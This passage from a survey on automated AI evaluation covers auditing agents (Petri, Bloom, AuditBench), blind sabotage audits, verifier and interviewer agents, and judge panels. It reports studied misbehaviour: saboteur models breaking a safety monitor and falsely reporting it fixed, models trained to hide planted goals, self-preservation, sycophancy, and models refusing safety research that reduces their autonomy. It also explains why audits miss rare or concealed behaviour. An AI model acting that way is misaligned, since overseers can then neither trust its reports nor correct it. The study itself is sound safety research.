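The scores also don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic explains that their absolute size depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly elicit the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Suppose a model misbehaves in half of the scenarios in which someone threatens to replace it, and in no others. If 20 of the 181 seeds contain such a threat, it misbehaves in about 5.5% of scenarios. Adding 40 more such seeds raises the figure to 13.6%, although the model hasn't changed. Neither figure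 is much use for predicting how the model behaves with ordinary users, who seldom threaten to replace it.

Comparisons between models are safer, because every target faces the same seeds, but a ranking still depends on the mix of seeds. If one model misbehaves only when users flatter it, adding more seeds about flattery could reverse the order. The ranking is best understood as applying to these scenarios, run by these auditors.

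Ranking models by failure rate is unsafe when researchers have searched for scenarios that make a model fail. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri this way in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They revised their scenarios until they found clear failures, then ran the finished versions 20 times per model. They warn readers not to rank models by the resulting rates. The scenarios often contain details tailored to the models used in the search, so a low rate for another model may only mean that the researchers didn't find the version that would make it fail. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a model that never fails could still have a true failure rate of up to 16% on that scenario, at 95% confidence.

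### Measuring one behaviour in depth

Petri covers many behaviours, each in little depth. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced *Bloom*, a companion tool that generates many scenarios about a single behaviour, for researchers who already know which one they care about. They suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to find out how widespread it is.

Bloom starts from a description of the behaviour and, optionally, some example transcripts. An agent works out what the behaviour involves and how it might appear. It then writes detailed scenarios, each with a situation, a user and a system prompt, and plays them out with the target. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Bloom doesn't use rollback, because steering a conversation until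 it goes wrong would distort this rate.

For the release, Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours, including self-preservation and sycophancy toward users with delusions, in 16 models. They generated three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour in each model, or 19,200 in all.

To check that Bloom measures what it should, researchers gave models system prompts that produced ten quirks. Neither the agent running the conversations nor the judge could see those prompts. Bloom distinguished the quirky model from its ordinary counterpart for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the quirky one.

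The researchers also labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the model and the humans ranked the transcripts in the same order. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying mistakes made by Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped both models.

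An elicitation rate depends heavily on which model runs the conversations, as well as on the target. One quirk made the target grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The quirky and ordinary models differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 ran the conversations and by about 6 points when other models did. Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to publish the full configuration with any Bloom result. Like Petri's scores, the rate describes invented scenarios and does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

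### Can the agents find a hidden flaw?

Researchers can measure how much an auditor misses only when they have planted the flaw themselves, so none of these results shows it. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. In a game run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of the four human teams found the hidden goal. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent without that knowledge as many times as they like.

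Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, used this advantage to test three agents at Anthropic.

| Agent | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigator | Find the hidden goal in the model from the earlier human game | 13% of single runs succeeded, and 42% of attempts that pooled many runs |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour named by a researcher | 88% of runs told models with the behaviour from models without it |
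| Red-teaming agent | Elicit concerning behaviour without being told what to look for | It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The investigator could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which partly reveal what happens inside a model. It often got stuck on an early hypothesis. The researchers therefore ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which roughly tripled the success rate.

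The 42% is lower than it could have been. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time. If the researchers pooled more than four runs, as "many" suggests, then probably either the investigators were making the same mistakes or the outer agent sometimes passed over a right answer. The 42% may also be inflated, because Bricken and colleagues developed the investigator on the same game they used to test it.

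The red-teaming agent is the closest of the three to Petri. Its 7 out of 10 includes human work, because a person had to review the many possibly concerning transcripts it produced. A reader of the post pointed out that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, doing research work poorly on purpose and cheating to pass tests when writing code. They found two others that the reader also considered dangerous, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. The agents may have missed the first two because those appear only during particular kinds of technical work, whereas a model can promote itself or seek a bond in almost any conversation.

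### AuditBench

Ten behaviours and one hidden goal are a small test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

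The training against confession was necessary for a fair test. Sheshadri and colleagues found that without it, the models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and the models trained on conversations did so on about 9%. The stronger of the two methods of training against confession cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then examined each target 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the target in the ordinary way, and it usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it listed at most ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a language model matched any of them to the planted behaviour.

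| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many varied inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

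In text completion, the target continues plain text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. All three can reveal things a model has learned to hide when it speaks as an assistant.

User sampling worked especially well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat because it had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. But when the target wrote the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies. With the helper model, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

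Without the helper, agents made poor use of the same techniques. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this part of a "tool-to-agent gap", where a tool can turn up good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Agents also sometimes misread the evidence. For the target that grew steadily more enthusiastic, Petri's summaries described the pattern directly, but agents took it for sycophancy and gave the wrong answer.

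Petri scored low, but the researchers ran its first version with 106 default seeds, most of which concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, while the planted behaviours were largely of other kinds. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri did help when a behaviour took a longer conversation to appear. Agents with its transcripts identified a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 without them. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, the number of successful runs fell from 60 to 37.

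Interpretability tools helped on some targets and hurt on others, but the target's training made a larger difference. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. On models trained on conversations, with the stronger training, it was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these a naturally misaligned model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a flaw that emerges gradually, in which case even the lower figure could be optimistic. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better, though.

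### Who relies on auditing agents

As of May 2026, Anthropic had used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. That month it handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs because it thought people would be more likely to see the results as neutral if no AI company controlled the tool (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 8 May 2026). The third version of Petri, released at the same time, includes Bloom and lets users modify the auditor and target separately. An add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by running the target with its real system prompt and software.

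The handover makes Petri more independent than the audits run with it, because a company that uses Petri on its own models still chooses the seeds, auditor and judge, and decides what to publish.

Outside evaluators also use Petri. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used an early version in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current tool as a collaboration with the institute's red team. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built on Petri to test whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to do its work badly on purpose.

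The researchers found no sabotage. An LLM judge flagged some transcripts, but people reviewed a subset of them and found only false alarms. Tuning the judge was hard without any real cases, so the researchers relied on human review instead. The audit also found that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help with safety research, for example when the research would reduce a model's autonomy.

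Rollback made it harder to report such results. Suppose an auditor tries three branches and the target refuses only in the first. The refusal rate is then 0% if only the final branch counts, 100% if a refusal in any branch counts, and 33% if the branches are averaged. Souly and colleagues report all three measures because none is obviously the right one.

### When an audit finds nothing

The main objection to auditing agents is that finding no harmful behaviour proves little, and Souly and colleagues raise this objection to their own work. They write that they might not catch a model inclined to sabotage research, because it might act only when highly confident of getting away with it, or wait for some other trigger. They also tried only a limited set of scenarios.

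Rare behaviour can escape an audit even if the model hides nothing. If a model misbehaved in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 362 conversations would have less than a 4% chance of including an example. The misbehaviour would still happen constantly, because people use these models so much. An auditing agent improves the odds of finding it by targeting situations where misbehaviour is likely, but this only helps if someone has guessed the right situations.

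Defenders of auditing can answer first that its positive findings don't have this problem. If a person confirms that a transcript shows a model deceiving its user, the model can deceive users in at least one situation, whatever its average scores are. Anthropic calls such findings informative in their own right. *Automated alignment evaluations have a place when used* similarly supports audits early in testing, where they can reject a bad model quickly and with little human effort, even though nobody should fully trust the results without human involvement.

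A clean audit can also count as evidence, and how much depends on the auditor's recall. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw and, for simplicity, that the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that probability to 7% if the audit would catch 70% of such flaws, to about 16% if it would catch 22%, and not at all if it would catch none. The 70% and 22% figures match the red-teaming agent's result and the average on AuditBench's hardest models, respectively, but they are only rough guides, because the agents in AuditBench knew there was something to find and real flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones.

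The most direct evidence comes from a blind test of Anthropic's own audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two benign versions and ran their internal implementation of Petri with the settings of a real audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were which.

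He identified all five correctly. He was more than 97% confident about each saboteur, and gave each benign model less than a 50% chance of being one. In one of the transcripts that revealed the saboteurs, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the detection functions return nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

The automated part of the audit did much worse alone. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two, but too few to raise the averages noticeably. If 20 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

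The averages were less useful than they might have been because even the benign models in the test behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as released ones. The saboteurs also made the auditor's job easier by misbehaving in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic.

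This makes a clean audit fairly good evidence against open sabotage, at least when a person reads the worst transcripts. It is much weaker evidence against the model that Souly and colleagues describe, because nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues propose harder games with models that underperform subtly, conceal their aims or behave well when they recognise a test. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* proposes that auditors search more aggressively for failures while keeping scenarios realistic.

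## Agents that question a model's reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Two mistakes may cancel out, a guess on a multiple-choice question may be lucky, or the model may have seen the answer in training. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 gave a correct final answer with errors in its working on 3% of a set of competition maths problems. The model solved only about 16% of the original problems, so flawed solutions could make up nearly a fifth of the successes counted by a grader that looks only at final answers.

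Single LLM judges often overlook an early mistake in a long solution, even when they can read the working. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because language models learn mostly from correct or nearly correct solutions. A judge that has read several plausible steps then tends to treat them as correct. It also does any arithmetic without a calculator or other tool, and can get it wrong.

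### Checking a solution claim by claim

Suppose a school orders 14 boxes of 24 pencils, keeps 36 pencils for staff and shares the rest equally among 20 pupils. A model works out how many each pupil gets:

1. 14 × 24 = 316 pencils in the order.
2. 316 − 36 = 280 pencils for the pupils.
3. 280 ÷ 20 = 14 pencils each.

The first step is wrong. The order contains 336 pencils, and each pupil gets 15. But the second and third steps follow from the first, and the answer is a whole number, so a single judge that doesn't redo the multiplication won't notice the error. A current model would usually catch a slip this obvious, but it could more easily miss one near the start of a 60-line solution.

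In *VerifiAgent*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) present an agent of the same name, built on GPT-4o. It would first list the facts in the question, split the solution into steps and look for gaps. It would then solve the problem itself with a tool, in this case Python, get 15 and reject the answer 14. This adds a tool to the method of Zheng and colleagues, who had GPT-4 solve each maths problem before grading it.

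AgentV-RL checks the solution in both directions. Its forward pass starts from the question, runs 14 × 24 in Python and finds the mistake. Its backward pass starts from the answer. If 20 pupils got 14 pencils each and the staff kept 36, the order contained 316 pencils, but 14 boxes hold 336, so 20 are missing. The backward pass is meant to catch solutions that look logical but ignore a condition in the question.

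*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It translates a step such as "14 × 24 = 316" into Lean, then tries to prove both the statement and its negation. Here it would prove the negation and report that the step is false. If it could prove neither, it would report that verification failed, which leaves the step in doubt.

These methods can disagree about a correct answer reached through faulty steps. Suppose the solution makes a second mistake, subtracting 36 from 316 to get 300. Each pupil now gets 15, which is correct. VerifiAgent's own solution also gives 15, so it may accept the work unless its first stage found a problem. A verifier that checks every step would find both mistakes.

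### What the verifiers gained

Han et al. and Zhang et al. each compared their agents with the same base model used as a single judge, and also ran the agents without tools.

| Test | Single judge | Agent without tools | Agent with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerifiAgent, competition maths (MATH) | 75% | 75% | 85% |
| VerifiAgent, logic puzzles (ProverQA) | 75% | 74% | 77% |
| VerifiAgent, general knowledge (StrategyQA) | 78% | 78% | 84% |
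| AgentV-RL, competition maths (MATH500) | 72.4% | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| AgentV-RL, Chinese entrance exam (Gaokao2023) | 51.9% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

The VerifiAgent rows show how often its verdict was right. The AgentV-RL rows show how often the verifier picked a solution with the right final answer from the 128 that a small model wrote for each problem. They therefore can't show how well the verifier detects bad reasoning behind a right answer.

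VerifiAgent beat the single judge on all seven datasets that Han and colleagues tried, by between 1 and 10 points. Its small gain on ProverQA is less impressive because GPT-4o solved about 75% of those puzzles, so a judge that accepted every solution would have scored about the same. Without tools, VerifiAgent did no better than the single judge on any of the three datasets in the table, so splitting a solution into steps seems to have helped little unless tools could check them.

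AgentV-RL appears to contradict this, because it kept most of its gain without Python. But Zhang and colleagues had trained their verifier on about 65,000 examples, and the single judge got no such training. With an untrained model, the same procedure beat the single judge by at most 2.6 points on the entrance exam, so much of the improvement probably came from the training. The agent also wrote more than three times as much text as the single judge.

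Outside maths, AgentV-RL raised the share of correct verdicts from 57% to 71% on programming problems and from 40% to 66% on questions that require facts from several sources. For these questions, AgentV-RL could search the web, unlike the single judge. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025), however, search slightly lowered a judge's scores on two benchmarks, perhaps because the results contained irrelevant material.

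HERMES is harder to compare with a single judge because it checks steps while the model is still solving the problem, and the model can try a different approach when a step fails. Ospanov and colleagues compared it with reward models, which are trained to score solutions. On the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 50% of problems in a single attempt. Using a reward model to pick the best of five attempts raised this to 60% at most, while a single attempt with HERMES reached 70%. The test has only 30 problems, so HERMES solved three more than the best reward model result.

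A Lean proof is as certain as a check can be, but it covers only the Lean statement, which may not match the model's original step. Human experts found that HERMES had faithfully translated 86% of the steps they examined on MATH and 80% on AIME. DeepSeek called the checker about ten times per AIME problem. If translation errors were independent, all the checked steps would be translated correctly in only about one AIME problem in ten. HERMES also failed to find a proof for about a quarter of the translated AIME steps. The steps it could neither prove nor disprove were most often in geometry, which Lean's library covers thinly.

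### Interviewing the model

An interviewer can ask the model questions, choosing each one after seeing the previous answer, while a verifier can only examine what the model has already written.

*KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 in two roles. An interviewer takes a question from an existing benchmark, looks at the target model's answer and asks follow-up questions on the same subject for up to five rounds. An evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 4 on qualities such as accuracy and logic, and can end the conversation if the target goes off topic or makes things up. Early replies count more toward the final score.

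To test KIEval's evaluator, three experts rated 100 exchanges from these interviews. The evaluator's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.81, compared with 0.52 for the single judge from MT-Bench. KIEval's evaluator was designed to grade this kind of exchange, which probably helped it.

Kim and colleagues' interviewer also gives hints. It first rewrites the benchmark question, for instance by replacing a number with an unknown. If the target answers incorrectly, the interviewer points towards the mistake and lets it try again. The interviewer then asks follow-up questions, such as how the target worked out a particular rate.

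Choosing follow-ups this way avoids a problem with fixed tests. In one MT-Bench conversation, the model must write four headlines and then change the second one. DeepSeek-Math answered the first request with Python code, so there was no second headline to change. Its score on the next turn was therefore a poor measure of how well it edits headlines.

In *JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the interviewer also adjusts the difficulty. A correct answer earns 1 point on an easy question, 1.5 on a medium one and 2 on a hard one. The interviewer then asks easy questions if the model's average is 0.5 or less, hard ones if it is above 1, and medium ones otherwise. It bases its questions on passages about related subjects, so it doesn't have to rely on its own memory. For example, when one model kept failing questions that involved both abdominal injuries and the duodenum, the interviewer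 identified that combination as the gap in the model's knowledge.

Shi and colleagues tested the interview's diagnosis by turning it into advice for the target and repeating the original questions. For comparison, they also tried advice based only on the target's answers to the fixed test. On medical exam questions, the score of GLM4-Flash, the weakest target, rose from 80.1% to 86.5% with advice from the fixed test and to 92.8% with advice from the interview. GPT-4.1's score rose from 85.0% to 89.8% and 92.4%, respectively. The interview evidently produced better advice, which is only indirect evidence that it was a better evaluation.

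### Interviews and memorised answers

Benchmark questions often end up in training data, and a model that has memorised the answers will look more capable than it is. Yu and colleagues recreated this problem by training versions of Llama 2 7B with and without the answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They then gave each version the fixed test and the interview.

| When the model saw the test answers | Fixed test | Interview score (out of 100) |
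| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 52.8% | 66.3 |
| During fine-tuning | 69.8% | 56.1 |
| During earlier training | 76.8% | 51.2 |

Memorising the answers raised the test score by up to 24 points and lowered the interview score by up to 15. Training another model on MT-Bench's 80 questions, with GPT-4's answers, also raised the score that MT-Bench's single judge gave it from 3.96 to 5.75 out of 10, but lowered its interview score from 62.6 to 57.5.

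Learning the answers to a science test shouldn't make a model worse at science, yet the contaminated models' interview scores fell. These models tended to go off topic and repeat themselves, so the extra training may have damaged their ability to hold a conversation, which affects interview scores as well as knowledge does. The official chat version of Llama 2 7B scored only 5 points higher than the clean model on the fixed test, but nearly 12 points higher in the interview. A large gap between a model's test and interview scores is a reason to suspect memorisation, but poor conversational ability could produce the same gap.

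Kim and colleagues got a similar result by simpler means. A model called OLMoE, trained on the MATH test questions alone, got 84% of them right in their original form and 8% after the interviewer rewrote them. A version trained on separate practice questions scored 10% and 5%. The drop came from the rewriting and didn't require a conversation, so a fixed test with reworded questions could have achieved much of the same effect. Even after the rewriting, most of the models trained on test questions scored slightly higher than those that weren't.

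### Hints and retries

An agent that questions a model can give away part of the answer. On a four-option question, learning that the first choice was wrong raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three. A useful hint helps more, as Han and colleagues found when they tested GPT-4o on MATH, where its initial accuracy was 69.4%. When GPT-4o retried the problems whose solutions VerifiAgent had rejected, its accuracy rose to 69.7% if it wasn't told the reason for the rejection and to 74.9% if it was.

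Hints can also change which model scores higher. In Kim and colleagues' interviews, Qwen2.5-Math solved 30% of the rewritten MATH problems on the first attempt and Llama 3.1 70B solved 25%. After two rounds of hints, Llama led 55% to 48%. Both rankings may be right, because the first measures unaided problem-solving and the second also measures how well a model uses help.

Kim and colleagues deal with this by reporting the score after each attempt separately and telling the interviewer not to reveal the answer. Human reviewers who checked samples of GPT-4o's work as interviewer judged about 90% of it sound, so some of its hints may have been bad. Across repeated interviews, the standard deviation between runs rose from 3.6 to 7.0 points over five attempts for maths, but fell for factual questions.

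### Comparing models that took different tests

An adaptive test gives each model different questions, so two models may both get 60% of JudgeAgent's follow-ups right even though one had harder questions. The points system partly adjusts for this, but its designers chose the weights by simple rules. Adaptive exams for people usually use questions whose difficulty examiners have already measured on many test-takers, which is impossible for a question the interviewer has just invented.

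*FACT-AUDIT* (2025) uses several agents to look for weaknesses in how a model checks facts. The agents write claims for the model to assess, grade its verdict and its justification separately, and then write new cases similar to those it got wrong. The separate grades let them count correct verdicts with poor reasons, which an accuracy score would not show.

But the agents tailor the new cases to one model's weaknesses, so Lynch and colleagues' warning against ranking models by failure rates from such a search also applies here.

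Researchers can rank models on a fixed set of questions and use adaptive questions for diagnosis. Kim and colleagues give every model the same rewritten opening questions, and say their follow-ups are more for understanding a model's behaviour than for comparing accuracy. KIEval uses only questions its evaluator can answer, which makes the grades more trustworthy but leaves out the questions most useful for testing a model stronger than the evaluator.

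### Explanations written after the fact

Verifiers and interviewers both depend on what the model writes, which may not show how it reached its answer. A model that remembers the answer to the pencil problem can still write three correct steps leading to 15, and a verifier will pass every step even though the model didn't need any of them. An interviewer who asks how the model got the answer may only get another sensible explanation. GPT-4o correctly answered 99% of follow-up questions on MATH problems it had already solved, so it could nearly always justify its answers, whether or not the justifications described what it had done.

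This hardly matters to someone who only wants to use the solution, because valid steps are valid wherever they came from. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model can solve the next problem. They learn more by changing the question than by asking for an explanation. For example, if the school orders 19 boxes, each pupil gets 21 pencils, so remembering 15 doesn't help the model.

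## The case for several judges that debate or vote

A panel of judges can help without gathering new evidence, because different models, or copies of one model in different roles, may make different mistakes. If a confident tone misleads one judge but not the others, their objections or votes can keep that mistake from deciding the verdict. Human evaluations often use several annotators for the same reason, and Chan and colleagues modelled ChatEval on this practice.

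### What a vote can fix

Suppose each judge is right in 80% of comparisons and their mistakes are independent, so one judge's error doesn't make the others more or less likely to err. A majority of three judges is then right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right in 51.2% of comparisons (0.8³) and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With nine judges, the figure is 98%. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

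Now suppose each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the judges share half of their mistakes. In one comparison in ten, a plausible falsehood fools every judge. In the rest, each judge errs independently one time in nine.

| | Independent mistakes | Half the mistakes shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge is right | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Majority of nine is right | 98.0% | 89.9% |
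| Nine judges agree but are wrong | 1 in 260,000 unanimous verdicts | 1 in 4 unanimous verdicts |

With shared mistakes, no number of judges can get above 90%. A standard formula converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example φ is 0.44, so nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones.

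*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were scored against the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by voting, but the panel reached 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone. On two other language datasets and a set of preference pairs, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

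That comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because identifying the best judge requires already having the right answers. The average judge in the first test scored 67.5%, so the vote did protect against choosing a poor judge. Some of the shared "errors" may also be defensible readings, since a third of the items were drawn from those people disagreed on most. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

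*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises treating a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence. In Kohli's test of nine judges, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 36.9% when any judge dissented. Unanimity is therefore a useful signal, but a much weaker one than it would be if the judges' errors were independent, which would predict an error rate of 0.02%.

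### Ways to organise a panel

In the simplest panel, each judge works alone and the system counts votes or averages scores. A second design divides the work by criterion. You et al. describe Multi-Agent Verification, in which each model checks a different aspect of an answer and the system adds up the approvals. When they ran it with a small open model, the panel scored 83% on RewardBench, a set of response pairs, where three single reward models of similar size scored 80% to 86%. On JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct answer, the panel scored 45% and the reward models scored 65% to 68%. The reward models were trained specifically for judging, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the panel.

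A meta-judge reads the verdicts and reasoning of several other judges, then either picks one of those verdicts as final or writes its own.

In a debate, the judges also respond to one another. ChatEval gives each judge a persona and shows it what the others have written. The judges don't have to agree, and at the end the system takes a majority vote or averages their scores. In one debate, they compared two similar lists of ways to deal with stress. Alice preferred the second list for its detail, Bob pointed out that the first was more concise, and Carol thought them equally good. The debate ended in a tie, which was also the human verdict.

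ChatEval agreed with human verdicts more often than a single judge did. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.0% with ChatGPT and from 61.3% to 63.8% with GPT-4, while individual human annotators averaged 71.7%. But the test had only 80 questions, so these gains amount to five more correct verdicts for ChatGPT and two more for GPT-4. Even if debate changed no other ChatGPT verdicts, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The gain disappeared when every judge had the same role description, and longer discussions brought no clear improvement.

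### Does the debate add anything to the vote?

ChatEval's comparison with a single judge doesn't separate the effect of discussing the answers from the effect of combining several opinions. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated these effects in *Debate or Vote*. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, then either counted their first answers as votes or let the copies debate.

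| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine debate setups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting beat every debate setup on average. For Qwen, its lead over the best debate setup came entirely from the simple arithmetic benchmark, and the two were level on the other six. Most of these benchmarks test question answering. In the one closest to judging, models predict which of two replies people preferred. The best debates did slightly better than voting there, but nearly every method scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

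Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that debate alone shouldn't be expected to help. Suppose each judge gives the right answer a 60% probability. On average, 60% of the other judges will vote for that answer, so a judge's expected probability after seeing their votes is still 60%. A particular debate may move the judges towards the truth or away from it, but these shifts cancel out on average.

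The proof assumes that judges count one another's answers and ignore the quality of the arguments. If good arguments persuade judges more often than bad ones, debate can beat a vote. Choi and colleagues got better results when they changed the procedure so that correct answers had more influence than wrong ones.

### What debate does to a judge's biases

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether panels reduce bias. Their judges compared pairs of answers, 480 from MT-Bench and 439 from CALM-Alignment, a collection based on human preferences. The researchers swapped the answers to test for position bias, padded one to test for verbosity bias, and added a claim that most people preferred one to test for bandwagon bias. To test for chain-of-thought bias, they told the judge to reason through the task before assessing the answers. For each bias, they measured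 how often the verdict stayed the same.

In the debates, a judge scored both answers, a critic challenged the scores, and the judge could revise them. The judge's verdict after three rounds was final. The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same after each change when the judge was R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a mid-sized open model. The critic was either another copy of that model or DeepSeek-V3.

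| Bias and dataset | Judge alone | Same model as critic, round 1 | Same model, round 3 | DeepSeek-V3 as critic, round 1 | DeepSeek-V3, round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position, MT-Bench | 77.2% | 69.6% | 70.2% | 59.4% | 61.7% |
| Position, CALM | 72.3% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Verbosity, MT-Bench | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.8% | 64.0% | 64.4% |
| Verbosity, CALM | 73.2% | 61.3% | 63.3% | 64.9% | 65.1% |
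| Bandwagon, MT-Bench | 72.8% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| Bandwagon, CALM | 68.9% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| Chain of thought, MT-Bench | 79.5% | 72.3% | 72.9% | 64.4% | 64.6% |
| Chain of thought, CALM | 82.6% | 74.5% | 75.4% | 62.6% | 65.1% |

Every figure fell in the first round and hardly recovered afterwards. Across all nine pairings of judge and critic, the first round lowered consistency by about 8 points on average, but the drop varied a lot between critics. With Llama-3.3-70B as the critic, position consistency on MT-Bench fell only from 77.2% to 75.4%.

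Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but the measure can't fully establish this because it counts every changed verdict, whichever way it went. A debate that made the judge more erratic would lower all four scores even if it didn't make the judge favour the first or longer answer more. Running the same debate twice on an unchanged prompt would show how much of the drop is noise. A changed verdict in the chain-of-thought test may even be an improvement, since GPT-4 graded maths better after solving the problem itself. Either way, a user gets a verdict that depends more on irrelevant details of the prompt.

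Meta-judges did much better. They were only 1.4 points less consistent than single judges on average, and no worse on position. A meta-judge that drew on four judges and wrote its own verdict was slightly more consistent on position than a single judge. For GPT-4o-mini on CALM-Alignment, position consistency rose from 79.3% to 85.4%. The paper's introduction says that writing a new verdict reduces bias more than selecting one, but its statistical test showed no significant difference.

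The researchers also tried adding one model debiased with PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers can't affect it. After three rounds with a PINE critic, GPT-4o-mini's position consistency on MT-Bench was 83.1%, compared with 79.3% alone and 64.8% after debating itself. Llama-3.3-70B gained less than a point over judging alone on MT-Bench, and on CALM-Alignment it ended 3.5 points lower. Adding PINE to a meta-judge's pool made little difference. Meta-judges selected its verdicts less often than chance, perhaps because PINE ran on an older model whose explanations were less convincing.

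### Why discussion can make verdicts worse

This is partly because Ma and colleagues encouraged the critic to disagree. A critic with that instruction will look for objections even when the first verdict was right, and a judge that gives those objections weight will sometimes change a correct verdict.

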